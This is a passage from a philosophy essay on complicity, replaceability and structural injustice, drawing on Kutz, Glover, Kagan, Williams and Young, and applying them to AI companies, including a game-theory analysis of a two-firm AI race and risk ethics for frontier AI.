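Finally, it matters whether others take the silence as approval. Lawford-Smith imagines a friend who tells a story in which he made a racist remark. Letting it pass cannot contribute to the remark, but it may lead him to think that such remarks are acceptable. If the chair of a company's release meeting asks for objections and the lead researcher says nothing, the others will reasonably conclude that she has none, so her silence has much the same effect as signing off on the release. They could not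 draw that conclusion from the silence of someone who was not at the meeting.

People who don't meet these conditions may still have a duty to respond. Stanbury and colleagues describe a doctor who never sells the extra treatments herself but knows that her colleagues do and says nothing. They call this acquiescence rather than complicity because she doesn't causally contribute to the sales. They think she still owes some moral response, though it could be as modest as raising her concerns with colleagues. Complicity is one of the grounds that philosophers give for a duty to blow the whistle, which is much more demanding.

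### When the harm may never happen

Suppose the executives hide the test results and release the agent, but the government cancels the programme a week later and nobody loses a payment. The deception is still wrong. Exposing thousands of claimants to the danger without their agreement is also wrong if the danger was serious and unjustified. Both wrongs are complete on the day of the release, so the researcher who signed the approval is complicit in them whatever happens afterwards.

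It is less clear whether she is as much to blame as she would have been if people had lost their homes. Tiffany (2023), in *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm*, describes two conflicting intuitions. When a woman shoots someone dead, the death seems to add to her blame, but it also seems wrong for blame to depend on luck. Lepora and Goodin argue that blame should not depend on luck, because morality should guide people before they act. They would judge a contribution by what the contributor could have expected at the time. Kutz reaches a similar view by varying the Tally case. Judge Tally would have behaved no better if a break in the wire had stopped his telegram, or if Ross had left town before his pursuers arrived. But Kutz concedes that punishing people for helping with a crime that never happens may make criminal law too concerned with controlling risk.

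Anyone who applies Lepora and Goodin's scheme to a risk has to decide which part of the scheme should account for the probability of harm. They define an act's centrality as the share of the ways the wrong could come about, weighted by probability, in which the act is necessary. Suppose the agent could cause wrongful stoppages in three ways, with chances of 6, 3 and 1 per cent, and the researcher's approval is necessary for the first two. Her centrality is 9 divided by 10, or 0.9. If each chance were ten times smaller, it would still be 0.9. Centrality therefore measures how much the harm would depend on her if it occurred, but not how likely it is to occur. Their measure of proximity partly reflects that likelihood, since they think responsibility weakens when many chances and choices still lie between the act and the wrong. One could include the rest in the badness score by treating the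 wrong as imposing a risk, which is worse when the harm is more likely or more serious.

Risk also changes what a contributor must intend or know to be complicit. Nobody at the company wanted claimants to lose their homes. Kutz can still hold the staff who worked on the release accountable, because they meant to take part in it and his principle covers harm that the group causes. Legal liability is much harder to establish, as his discussion of American government lawyers shows. After the September 2001 attacks, these lawyers wrote memos that gave legal cover for abusive interrogations. The policy may also have led to abuses at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq that the lawyers did not intend. Kutz writes that American courts would have to accept recklessness in place of intention to convict the lawyers as accomplices to those abuses. He sees strong arguments against this change, but thinks that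 if it is justified at all, it is in cases where people knew of extremely grave risks.

On Lepora and Goodin's account, the researcher is complicit only if she knew, or was at fault for not knowing, that the risk was wrong to take. If she studied the evidence carefully and judged the danger small, she may not be to blame even if she was mistaken. She doesn't have that excuse if she didn't read the test results because she suspected they would show a serious danger.

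## Does it matter if one person makes no difference or would be replaced?

Kutz holds the bomber crews accountable for the bombing of Dresden, although no single crew changed the outcome. At most, this settles how to judge the crews afterwards. Someone deciding whether to take part can still ask what good refusing would do.

A person may think her choice makes no difference because her share is too small, as the nurse could say of her pension's holding in the AI company. Or she may think somebody else would step in, as the engineer could say that a colleague would have written the tests if she had refused. This second excuse is called replaceability. The two excuses need separate answers because a tiny share may still add something to a total, while a replaceable person may do much of the harm herself and yet leave the world as it would have been without her.

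The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined both excuses in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on the paper, he thought that people who say their contribution is too small to matter often suffer from a "size illusion". A donor, for example, sees that her gift will not end a famine and concludes that it will not help anyone, though it may save a life.

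### Harms too small to feel

The excuse that one person makes no difference is harder to dismiss when no victim can feel what any one person does. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells Glover's example of a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred tribesmen are eating lunch. On the first raid, each bandit eats one man's lunch. A week later the bandits have qualms, but notice that each lunch consists of 100 beans, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody would miss one bean, yet the bandits again leave with all 10,000. Glover concludes that each bandit does a hundredth of the total harm, which is one lunch's worth, as on the first raid.

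The philosopher Parfit (1984) gives a grimmer version in *Reasons and Persons*. A thousand torturers used to inflict severe pain on one victim each. Now each torturer presses a button that turns up the current very slightly for all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

Glover's method of dividing the harm gives the right answer here, but it goes wrong elsewhere. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) imagines five people who together save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. If each is credited with saving five lives, the fifth person seems justified in joining the others even though she could have saved someone else, who will now die. Parfit preferred to say that the torturers' victims suffer real harms that they cannot perceive. But it is hard to see how a pain could get worse without feeling any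 worse.

Kagan denies that a case like the torturers' is possible. He imagines one victim and a machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. Suppose someone asks the victim whether he is in pain after each switch is flipped. He says no when all the switches are off and yes when they are all on. If no switch made a difference he could feel, he would give the same answer each time and still say no at the end. So at least one switch must make a noticeable difference, and nobody who flips a switch can be sure that theirs isn't the one that does.

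According to Asker (2023) in *The problem of collective impact*, the philosopher Julia Nefsky thinks that arguments like this fail and that some harms may build up with no sharp steps. She may well be right, because Kagan proves only that the victim's answer must change somewhere, and people can change their minds about a borderline feeling without feeling anything new.

Some philosophers accept the excuse that one person makes no difference, at least in some cases. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2005 that people aren't obliged to give up a Sunday drive for fun in a gas-guzzling car, because nobody can trace any flood or heatwave to that drive.

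### A small chance of a large effect

Many of the harms people cause together do have sharp steps. Kagan describes a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. He takes no notice of most individual sales. But a shopper who doesn't know how many chickens he will sell that day has a 1 in 25 chance of making the difference to whether he orders another crate. Her expected effect, which is the size of the possible effect multiplied by its probability, is

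1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken.

The shopper can work out her expected effect without knowing the size of the crate. If the butcher orders N chickens after every N sales, she has a 1 in N chance of affecting N chickens, so her expected effect is 1/N × N, or one chicken, whatever N is. Similarly, a person with a 1 in N chance of tipping a decision that affects N people would affect one person on average.

Whether a shopper's purchase makes a difference depends on how many people buy chickens that day, not on her place in the queue. If 67 people buy, the butcher orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one of them, even the 50th, had stayed at home. If exactly 50 people buy, each of them could have spared 25 chickens by staying away. A shopper normally cannot predict the day's total, and Kagan admits that his calculation fails if she can. If she knew that exactly 66 other people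 would buy, she would also know that her own purchase would not change the butcher's order.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people usually know enough to tell that buying one item has an expected effect of less than one extra item produced. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One purchase could in principle trigger 5,000 extra shirts. But for the expected effect to be one shirt, the chance of this would have to be 1 in 5,000, and given Richard's record it is far smaller. The unsold shirts are a buffer that absorbs small changes in demand.

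Budolfson does not calculate the chance. The figures below show how much it can vary, assuming that the other customers' purchases follow a bell curve with the spread as its standard deviation.

| Sales Richard expects | Spread | Chance that one purchase tips the total | Expected extra shirts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 500 | 1 in 82 billion | 0.00000006 |
| 15,000 | 1,500 | 1 in 28,000 | 0.18 |
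| 18,000 | 500 | 1 in 1,250 | 4 |

A purchase does almost nothing when sales are steady and far from the threshold, but when they are close to it, a purchase does four times as much as Kagan calculates. Kagan's answer of one is right for a shopper who has no idea how near the threshold is, but Budolfson argues that most shoppers have some idea. Budolfson compares buying meat to voting in an election where one candidate has a reliable lead. He also says that American ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and budgets allow, so a tiny change in the price of beef hardly affects the size of their herds.

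Richard Chappell replies in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that the best arguments against acting as an individual are equally arguments against acting as a group. If the buffer is so large that all the willing boycotters together could not exceed it, the boycott is pointless for all of them. If they could exceed it, each of them has a better chance of changing the outcome than Budolfson suggests. This seems right where the boycotters can expect one another to act, but it is less help to someone with good evidence that the others will not.

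A buffer can also grow with sales. Suppose Richard always printed a third more shirts than he had sold the month before. Each extra sale would then lead him to print about 1.3 extra shirts, so the waste would make each customer's effect larger. To judge the effect of one purchase, we therefore need to know how the people who run a system decide how much slack to keep, not just that it has some. Whether an investor's sale of shares has any effect depends on similar details.

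### Helping without making the difference

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, thinks an act can help to bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it. Her main example comes from Parfit. Ten thousand men in a desert are suffering from thirst, and ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart. The driver will share the water equally among the men, so each pint gives each man about one extra drop. No man will feel the difference a single pint makes, yet it seems natural to say that everyone who pours in a pint is helping.

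According to Asker, this requires that when a person adds her pint, the men could still go without relief partly because too few people gave water, and could still get relief partly because enough people did. Suppose passengers are bailing out a leaking ship with buckets, unaware that infallible pumps will start just in time. They may be part of the cause if the ship stays afloat, but they are not helping, because it was never going to sink.

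In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), Nefsky argues that Kutz's idea of taking part in a joint project cannot replace this account. If a pint is useless to the thirsty men, it is odd to call pouring it "doing one's part" in relieving them. Kutz could say that pouring the water expresses solidarity, but a person could also do that by holding up a banner and keep her water. This objection is strong if Kutz's principle has to guide people's choices, but much weaker against his verdict on the bomber crews, which concerns blame for a harm that has already happened.

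Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails by her own standards, one of which is that the reason to help must be strong enough to outweigh a minor inconvenience. Almost anything is possible, so even a voter whose candidate is thirty points behind can imagine a surprise win. If that remote possibility gives her as strong a reason to vote as a close race would, the account is too demanding. If the reason weakens as a win becomes less likely, it may be as slight as the expected effects Budolfson describes. Nefsky still seems right that "would it have happened anyway?" and "did I help?" are different questions, but someone deciding how much to give up for a cause also needs some idea of the odds.

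### When someone else would do it

The objection that someone else would do the work anyway is harder to answer by adding up consequences, because refusing may really make no difference. Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *Utilitarianism* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would push the research along faster. The older chemist wants George to have the job partly because this rival's zeal worries him.

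A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would say George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Glover broadly agreed with this reasoning and held that an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong. But he warned that some acts have further effects that are easy to miss. For example, a party that loses votes looks less worth voting for, and so loses more. Williams thought side effects of this kind could not change the verdict on George, because George is too obscure to set an example and a consistent utilitarian would have to regard George's guilt about taking the job as irrational.

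Even so, a consequentialist should check the older chemist's prediction. If George takes the post, the keen rival may find work in another weapons laboratory. George may also slow the research less than he expects once he has a salary to protect. Or the post might stay empty for a year if he refuses it, which would delay the research by a year. MacAskill (2014), writing on career choice, argues that every moral theory should count making a difference as one important consideration. If so, everyone has a reason to ask these questions, although George's decision need not depend on them alone.

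Williams thought the consequentialist verdict on George was wrong even if the prediction was right. Consequentialism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Williams objected that this ignores whose plans are being carried out. George may have built his life around opposing these weapons. Williams wrote that it is absurd to expect him to set that opposition aside because another man's ambitions have changed which choice has the best consequences. Expecting this of George would cut him off from the convictions he acts on, and so attack his integrity in the literal sense of his wholeness as a person.

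Other considerations can outweigh integrity, however. In Williams's companion example, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot but offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visiting botanist, will kill the other one. Williams supposed that Jim probably should, but he didn't think this was obvious. The captives are in front of Jim and begging him to accept, while the people George might protect are unknown and may never be in danger. If George were certain to save thousands of people by slowing the research, his refusal would be much harder to defend. Those people would have no more reason to care about his integrity than the captives have to care about Jim's.

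Another reply to George is to ask what would happen if everyone reasoned as he is invited to. Glover was not persuaded by this test, because the answer depends on how one describes the act. There would be more weapons if every chemist took a weapons job, but there might be fewer if every reluctant chemist took one to keep out somebody keener. The test works better when the people offering the excuse are one another's replacements. If two chemists both oppose the research, and each takes a job in it only because the other would, their excuses are true only because both rely on them, and would be false if both refused.

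The excuse that someone else would do it anyway fails in the worst cases. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*, a short piece on the use of this excuse to defend British arms sales, points out that almost anyone who took part in torture or worked in a death camp could have said the same. This shows that replaceability cannot justify everything, but it could still count for someone in a different position from a torturer, such as an engineer who writes software tests.

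*If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) found that people hold someone more responsible for an outcome when she would have been harder to replace. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) used an economic experiment to test whether people justify selfish choices with the excuse that someone else would otherwise make them. People did not use the excuse where a social norm already condemned the choice, but without such a norm they were more inclined to act selfishly if another participant would otherwise have done so. The excuse may therefore be most tempting in new industries, where people have not yet agreed on what is unacceptable.

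### Two companies in a race

An AI company that fears its own technology may still argue that it has to keep building, because a less careful rival would take the lead if it stopped. This is like George's case, except that George's rival was willing to take the job whatever George did, while a rival company may be building only because the first one is.

Suppose there are two companies, Alder and Birch, and Alder is more careful. The invented payoffs below show how good each company considers each outcome, counting its profits and its own fear of a catastrophe. The last column gives the risk to everyone else.

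| What happens | Payoff to Alder | Payoff to Birch | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build | 2 | 2 | 12% |
| Only Alder builds | 3 | 0 | 8% |
| Only Birch builds | 0 | 3 | 12% |
| Both stop | 4 | 4 | 1% |

If Birch is going to build anyway, Alder loses 2 by stopping and the public is no safer. But the effect on safety depends entirely on the 12 per cent in the third row. If Birch would become more reckless without a careful competitor, that figure might be 15 per cent, and Alder would make things worse by stopping. If Birch was cutting corners only to keep up with Alder, it might be 9 per cent, and stopping would make everyone safer. The race argument is therefore a prediction about what the rival would do, and the company that makes it has a large financial interest in believing it.

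Birch cannot use the same argument, because if Birch stops alone, the danger falls from 12 to 8 per cent. When two companies each say the other is less careful, at least one of them is wrong, unless they are careful about different things.

Both companies would rather stop together than go on racing. Each would stop if it were sure the other would, because 4 is better than 3. Game theorists call this an assurance game. But Alder cannot be sure. If *p* is the chance that Birch stops, Alder can expect 4*p* from stopping and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from building, so stopping is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. More competitors make this harder. If Alder had four rivals and the plan worked only if all of them stopped, a 90 per cent chance for each would not be enough, because the chance that all four stop would be about 66 per cent, just below two-thirds.

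Now suppose that building alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner would take the whole market. Each company does better by building, whether or not the other does, although both still prefer stopping together to racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust will not solve it, because each company would gain by breaking its promise. A government penalty might solve it by reducing the value of building alone. If the penalty reduced that value by 2, it would fall back to 3 and the companies would again need only assurance.

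So even if Alder is right that stopping alone is futile, this excuses it only while the others keep building. If it is sincere, it should be willing to stop when they do, and to say so in a form they can check. It should also try to bring about a joint stop by proposing an agreement, accepting inspections and supporting laws that would bind every company, including itself. Held's argument about the bystanders supports this, since she thought people could be to blame for failing to organise when they could stop a harm only together. A company that says the race forces it to keep building is hard to believe if it lobbies against any rule that would end the race.

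Alder must also stay more careful than Birch, which may be difficult if it has to move fast to stay ahead. If it drops its safeguards to keep up, the public gains nothing from having Alder in the race. Williams would add that Alder is still answerable for its own part. He thought the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", and a company that says this about its competitors is usually exaggerating too. If Birch does stop, Alder can no longer argue that Birch would take its place, and Alder alone would be responsible for the difference between a 1 per cent and an 8 per cent danger.

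## What do people owe when an injustice comes from a system rather than a culprit?

An inquiry into the benefits case could probably find out who approved the release and who hid the test results. Other harms result from thousands of people acting within the rules, and an inquiry into one of these might find no culprit. The American political theorist Iris Marion Young, who died in 2006, spent her last years working out what people owe in such cases.

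Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. She has to move because a developer has bought her building to turn it into condominiums. She can't afford the few flats near the mall, and the cheaper ones are a long bus ride away, so she spends her savings on a car. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months of searching, she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from work, then learns that the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent. She no longer has the money and may become homeless.

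Sandy has a steady job and keeps to the rules. Her trouble is not just bad luck, since anyone could predict a shortage of cheap flats in a prosperous city with little non-profit housing. But no one person's action explains it. Her landlord sold the building, as he had every right to do. The developer expected young professionals moving back to the centre to buy. Planners decided long ago where the roads and railway lines would run. Even Sandy's own wish to live in the suburbs, which many people share, helps push up rents she cannot pay.

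As Barry and Ferracioli (2013) note in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young did not deny that Sandy might have avoided all this by training for a better job before she had children. But Young thought this had little bearing on whether Sandy suffers an injustice, which depends on whether anyone should be so vulnerable.

Young's other main case is the clothing industry. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) describes workers, most of them female and some only 13 or 14, who sew for 10 to 16 hours a day in busy seasons, often in hot rooms with blocked exits. Employers threaten, sack or beat those who try to organise. The employers are to blame for this, but many are close to insolvency and compete for orders from firms higher up a long supply chain. The American retailer J.C. Penney, for example, bought from an importer, which passed its specifications to an exporter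 in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which hired factories, which sent some of the work out to people's homes. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. The governments of poorer countries could regulate the factories more strictly, but they need the jobs and compete for investment.

Young calls both cases structural injustice. By her definition, this exists when institutions and people's actions within them together put large groups under systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities. The same institutions and actions must also let others dominate or give them abundant opportunities. The structures include rules, habits, resources and physical surroundings such as the railway lines. They last only because people keep acting in the ways the structures make easy.

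### Two models of responsibility

People usually assign responsibility by what Young calls the liability model. They look for a person or organisation whose action caused the harm, then check that the person or organisation acted voluntarily and knew enough about the situation. Young still wanted to use this model for people such as a factory manager who commits a crime by hiring thugs to beat workers. But a shopper cannot trace how the price she paid for a shirt affected any particular worker, so on this model she seems to owe the workers nothing.

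On Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice shares responsibility for changing those processes. She draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that we have obligations to the people whose activity we take for granted in our own plans. A shopper who expects to find cheap shirts, for example, relies on somebody to sew them. Arendt tied political responsibility to membership of a community that no voluntary act can dissolve, which seemed to leave out the engineer and the nurse. Young ties it to taking part in a process, so it can include both of them and extend across borders.

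She contrasts the two models on five points.

| | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | Finding one party guilty usually clears the others | Convicting the factory manager clears neither the brand nor the shopper |
| What is wrong? | Someone departed from acceptable conditions | The normal conditions are themselves unacceptable |
| Past or future? | Mainly the past, since the harmful event is over | Mainly the future, since the harm will continue unless people intervene |
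| Is it shared? | Each party answers for its own act | All contributors share it, since nobody can isolate their own part |
| How does one discharge it? | By taking a punishment or paying compensation | Only by joining with others to change the process |

Sweatshops arise partly from normal conditions, such as high unemployment near the factories and brands that spend more money and attention on advertising than on working conditions. Few people consider either a crime. Changing these conditions takes collective action, which is why anti-sweatshop activists seldom ask for a bad factory to close. Iris Marion Young expects that two more would open elsewhere, and she doubts that one shopper's private boycott would change anything.

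Her 2003 list included discretion instead of collective action. People must do something about the injustices they take part in, but they have a good deal of freedom to decide what. She kept this idea in her later work and relied on it heavily in her replies to critics.

Young also had a practical reason for separating this responsibility from blame. People who feel accused tend to defend themselves and point at someone else, which makes them harder to organize. Barry and Ferracioli doubt this because they think the anti-sweatshop movement won over shoppers partly by blaming large companies such as Nike. Neither side offers much evidence, and both could be right, since a campaign that makes Nike's executives defensive may still win over shoppers.

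### What each person should do

Nobody has time to work on every injustice they contribute to. In her unfinished book *Responsibility for Justice* (Oxford University Press, 2011), Young proposes four things to consider when deciding what to do.

One consideration is power, since people and organisations should concentrate on the processes they can influence most. A clothing brand can press factory owners directly to improve conditions, while a shopper can only press the shop. But powerful agents often profit from things as they are, so Young thinks people with less power need to push them.

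People can have privilege without power. Affluent home buyers, for example, have little influence over the housing market, but they benefit from it and could adjust to a fairer one without serious hardship. Young thinks they should contribute more to organised efforts at reform because of this privilege, not because they are to blame.

Victims have the greatest interest in ending an injustice. Garment workers have the most to gain from better conditions and know the most about the present ones. Young cites research finding that employers' factory inspection schemes often fail, or even harm workers, when they leave the workers out.

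The last is collective ability. Risse's 2011 review of the book, *Responsibility for Justice*, explains this as the ability to mobilise resistance. Some people already belong to a body that can act. In April 2003, for example, Milwaukee's city council voted unanimously to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met certain labour standards. The same number of people shopping separately could not have done nearly as much.

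Young's remarks about interest lead to her most contested claim, that victims share the responsibility. The philosopher Carol Gould objects that this comes close to blaming them for their own situation. Young replies that responsibility in her model does not imply blame, and that well-meaning outsiders can do harm if they act without the people they want to help. She adds that where workers are not free to organise, they can meet their responsibility only with support from others, who can publicise their complaints, give them money and pressure whoever is blocking a union.

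Schiff, in *Power and Responsibility*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Young treats power as something people either have or lack, and so excludes those without it from the group that shares responsibility. They would then be much like Arendt's stateless people, who belong to no community and so are responsible for nothing. This seems to misread Young, given what she wrote about victims. But Schiff also argues that we should ask how people can become more able to respond, not only who can respond now. Buying a shirt is so ordinary that the buyer may never notice her connection to the person who made it, and more money or influence would not help her notice. Young's four considerations are of little use to someone who has not seen that she is involved.

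### Can people ignore the duty and stay blameless?

Suppose a shopper learns about sweatshops, could easily join a campaign, and does nothing for twenty years. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's book, argued that someone who puts off a forward-looking responsibility for too long may become blameworthy. Barry and Ferracioli ask whether Young would disregard such past failures. If she would, people have little incentive to act now, since they will owe nothing extra later. It would also be unfair, because a country that cannot afford to help workers after wasting money on its army could leave more of the cost to countries that had been prudent. But if Young would hold people to account for them, her view moves much closer to the liability model.

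Young thought we can criticise people who do nothing, too little or something counterproductive, but she distinguished this from blaming them. Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, finds the distinction underdeveloped and guesses that Young meant something like a teacher's comments on a student's essay. If so, the criticism would be strangely mild for someone who had been indifferent to an injustice for twenty years.

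Gunnemyr thinks Young could accept Nussbaum's point. A new chief executive is not to blame for the losses she inherits, but she is to blame if she ignores them. People can likewise acquire a responsibility without being at fault, and still be to blame if they neglect it. This answer seems right, and it preserves most of Young's theory, because her main claim was about where the responsibility comes from.

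Young leaves so much to discretion that it is still hard to say when someone has failed. A shopper who ignored sweatshops may have spent those years campaigning for cheaper housing. It is easier to justify blaming someone who had the time, knowledge and opportunity to act but did nothing about any injustice she took part in, or a company with one obvious injustice in its own supply chain.

### Does taking part decide who is responsible?

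Under Young's model, people are responsible for changing an unjust process if and only if they take part in it. Gunnemyr denies that taking part is either necessary or sufficient for this responsibility.

Many campaigners against fur farming neither buy nor wear fur. If only participants are responsible, these campaigners are wrong to think they have a responsibility to protest. Gunnemyr also discusses brothels in Thailand that hold teenage girls in debt bondage, an example from the political philosopher Maeve McKeown. The customers and owners take part in this trade, but they are the least likely to end it. If a group of outsiders could reduce the trade without sacrificing much, it seems they should.

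McKeown answers that everyone in the global economy is connected to everyone else in it, so there are hardly any outsiders. Gunnemyr replies that it is odd to think I must oppose slavery in Thailand because I buy bread at my local supermarket. McKeown's answer also leaves out anyone outside the global economy. If scientists who lived entirely cut off from it invented something that would greatly improve conditions in garment factories, they presumably ought to share it if they could do so with little sacrifice.

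Young could say that the scientists have a duty to help, like someone who passes a drowning child, but that this is a duty of humanity, not justice. She did accept that we owe some things to people merely because they are human. This reply saves her model but makes it less important, because taking part in the system would no longer determine who ought to act. Gunnemyr also points out a tension in Young's view, in which a person's abilities largely determine what they should do but have no bearing on whether they are responsible.

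The other half of the claim fails because some participants cannot reasonably do anything. A girl locked in a brothel has no responsibility to reform the trade. A garment worker may be able to join a union, but if she would lose the wages that feed her children, her duty to them comes first. Young's appeal to discretion covers only people who can act later, and those who will never get the chance do not deserve even mild criticism.

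Gunnemyr therefore suggests that taking part in an injustice gives people a *pro tanto* obligation, meaning a real reason to act that stronger reasons can outweigh, and that people with no reasonable opportunity to act are excused altogether. He suspects that participation matters only because people who take part in an injustice usually help to cause it, are to blame for it, benefit from it, can reduce it, or have ties to its victims. Any of these could give someone a responsibility to act, and some apply to outsiders too.

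This proposal is less elegant than Young's, but it avoids a gap in her theory. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) points out that Young never explains what "connection" means. If it means depending on the unjust process, it is hard to see why victims share the responsibility. If it means causing the injustice, she has already said that no individual's contribution can be traced. Gunnemyr's list also helps more with questions Young left open, such as whether a shareholder is still responsible after she sells her shares. She might be, since she keeps the profits she has already made.

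### When powerful people are to blame

Barry and Ferracioli think Young gave up on liability too early. She assumed that a person is liable for a harm only if the harm would have been smaller without that person's contribution. Courts often reject this test. If two people each light a fire big enough to destroy a house, and the fires merge, both are liable although neither made the difference. So many people could be liable for sweatshops at once. Barry and Ferracioli would include anyone who helps to sustain the unjust rules, could find out how to reform them, and could act without great sacrifice. Young excuses people who cannot act, so the group she holds responsible is not very different. Much of the dispute is about what to call their obligation, because by liability Barry and Ferracioli mean a duty to remedy the harm, not blame.

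They disagree with Young more deeply about Sandy. They think Sandy's situation results largely from bad choices by political leaders and their supporters. Governments decide how much to spend on social housing and whether investors may leave flats empty. Young did blame governments that fail to enforce their own labour laws. But she also wrote that executives of multinational retailers "rightly become indignant" when activists seem to blame them for conditions in the factories.

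McKeown's solution, in *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024), is to distinguish three types of structural injustice according to what powerful agents are doing. The examples below are invented variations on Sandy's city.

| Type | What it is | Sandy's city | Are the powerful to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Many separate activities add up to an injustice that nobody intended | Jobs move to the suburbs faster than anyone could build homes there | No |
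| Avoidable | Powerful agents could reduce the injustice, but it continues | The council has money for social housing and spends it on a stadium | Yes, for failing to act |
| Deliberate | Powerful agents keep the injustice going because it benefits them | Large landlords lobby against new building to keep rents high | Yes, for perpetuating it |

Young's theory fits the first row best. In the other two rows, there are people to blame as well as a process to change. *With Power Comes Responsibility* mainly argues that the most powerful agents are the most culpable, but McKeown gives everyone else some responsibility too. According to The Irish Times (2024), she thinks people wrongly equate responsibility with blame, and so conclude that an injustice they did not cause is none of their business. A tenant in the third city has done nothing wrong, but she can still help expose the landlords' lobbying.

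An injustice can also change from one type to another over time. If, five years later, the council in the first city could afford to build homes and chose not to, the injustice would have become avoidable. This is another way to reach Nussbaum's conclusion, at least for those with power.

Vittorio Bufacchi complains that McKeown never defines "injustice" and says too little about intention, on which the deliberate type depends. For example, a retailer that demands lower prices every year may know that factories will cut wages but not want them to, and it is unclear whether the resulting injustice is avoidable or deliberate. On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, the retailer's executives would have a case to answer either way, because knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough. The type of injustice would affect how much blame they deserve more than whether they deserve any.

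### Changing a system from inside a role

Critics also say that Young's model does not tell people what to do. In an undergraduate thesis, *How to Rectify Structural Injustice*, Delva imagines a landlord, Mark, who supports his family by letting a few properties. Sandy applies for one but has only half the deposit, so Mark reluctantly chooses an applicant who has all of it. Mark knows that he is contributing to the housing problem, but he already spends his free time organising against racism. Young's model seems to permit him to ignore the problem, since it lets him choose which injustice to work on. But if every landlord had a similar excuse, none would do anything about housing.

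Risse defends Young here, and thinks she gave citizens more concrete guidance than almost any other philosopher. She told them to start public discussions, publicise the harm and criticise powerful agents who allow it. This advice is useful to a campaigner, but less so to Mark when he has two applications on his desk.

The philosopher Robin Zheng tries to fill this gap with her role-ideal model. In a housing market, for example, people act as landlords, tenants, agents, lenders and officials. Each does roughly what others expect of someone in that role, and this keeps the market working as it does. But a role rarely dictates everything a person does in it. Zheng therefore asks people to perform their roles with a clear view of how those roles affect others, and to test the limits of what people in those roles normally do. If enough people push in the same direction, the expectations change,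 and the structure changes with them. *Structural Responsibility* similarly argues that people should use their own positions to disrupt whatever keeps an unjust structure in place.

Mark could let Sandy pay the deposit in instalments, for example, and urge other landlords to do the same. An engineer could insist that her team treat an unfinished safety test as a failed one. Neither has to become a full-time activist, which partly answers the complaint that Young demands too much. The proposal is less useful to people whose roles leave them little freedom. A letting agent who turned away the richer applicant might lose his job to someone who would not, so he would be wiser to push for change together with other agents.

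It also matters which limits people try to change. If Mark accepts Sandy's half-deposit, she has a home, but the city has no more flats than before and the other applicant has to keep looking. Mark would do more about the shortage by supporting new housing at planning meetings, even though more flats would probably lower the rents he can charge.

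## Is building frontier AI the kind of wrong these theories are about?

In the benefits case the company hid its test results, which is plainly wrong. It is harder to say whether building frontier AI is wrong when a company breaks no law and hides nothing. An engineer can be complicit only if what she contributes to is wrong, and Young's social connection model applies only where there is an injustice. If developing these systems is a reasonable risk, like testing a new drug, then funding or working on them does not by itself make anyone complicit in a wrong or responsible for an injustice.

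Critics accuse AI companies of endangering everyone, exploiting workers and gathering too much power. These accusations need separate arguments, because the danger is mostly in the future and people dispute its size, while the exploitation is happening now.

### When may people put others at risk?

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Häggström (2025), describes a family in a taxi that reaches a bridge just as the bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing all four people in the car. Any sane family would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to the head of an AI company who is about to release a more capable model. The model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it may put eight billion lives at stake, and nobody knows the odds. Unlike the driver, the executive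 has not asked the people at risk. Häggström concludes that the executive has an even stronger duty to hold back.

The driver would wrong the family by jumping without permission, perhaps because people have a right not to be put at risk. But almost everything people do puts somebody at risk, including driving carefully to work, so such a right would seem to forbid almost everything. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* considers two ways to rescue the right. It might forbid only risks above some threshold, or it might allow any risk as long as people pay compensation for infringing the right. The paper argues that both have serious practical problems, and that the objection looks fatal unless someone can say where the threshold lies. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* adds that a threshold is implausible if it ignores benefits, since an ambulance driver may take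 chances on the road that a street racer may not.

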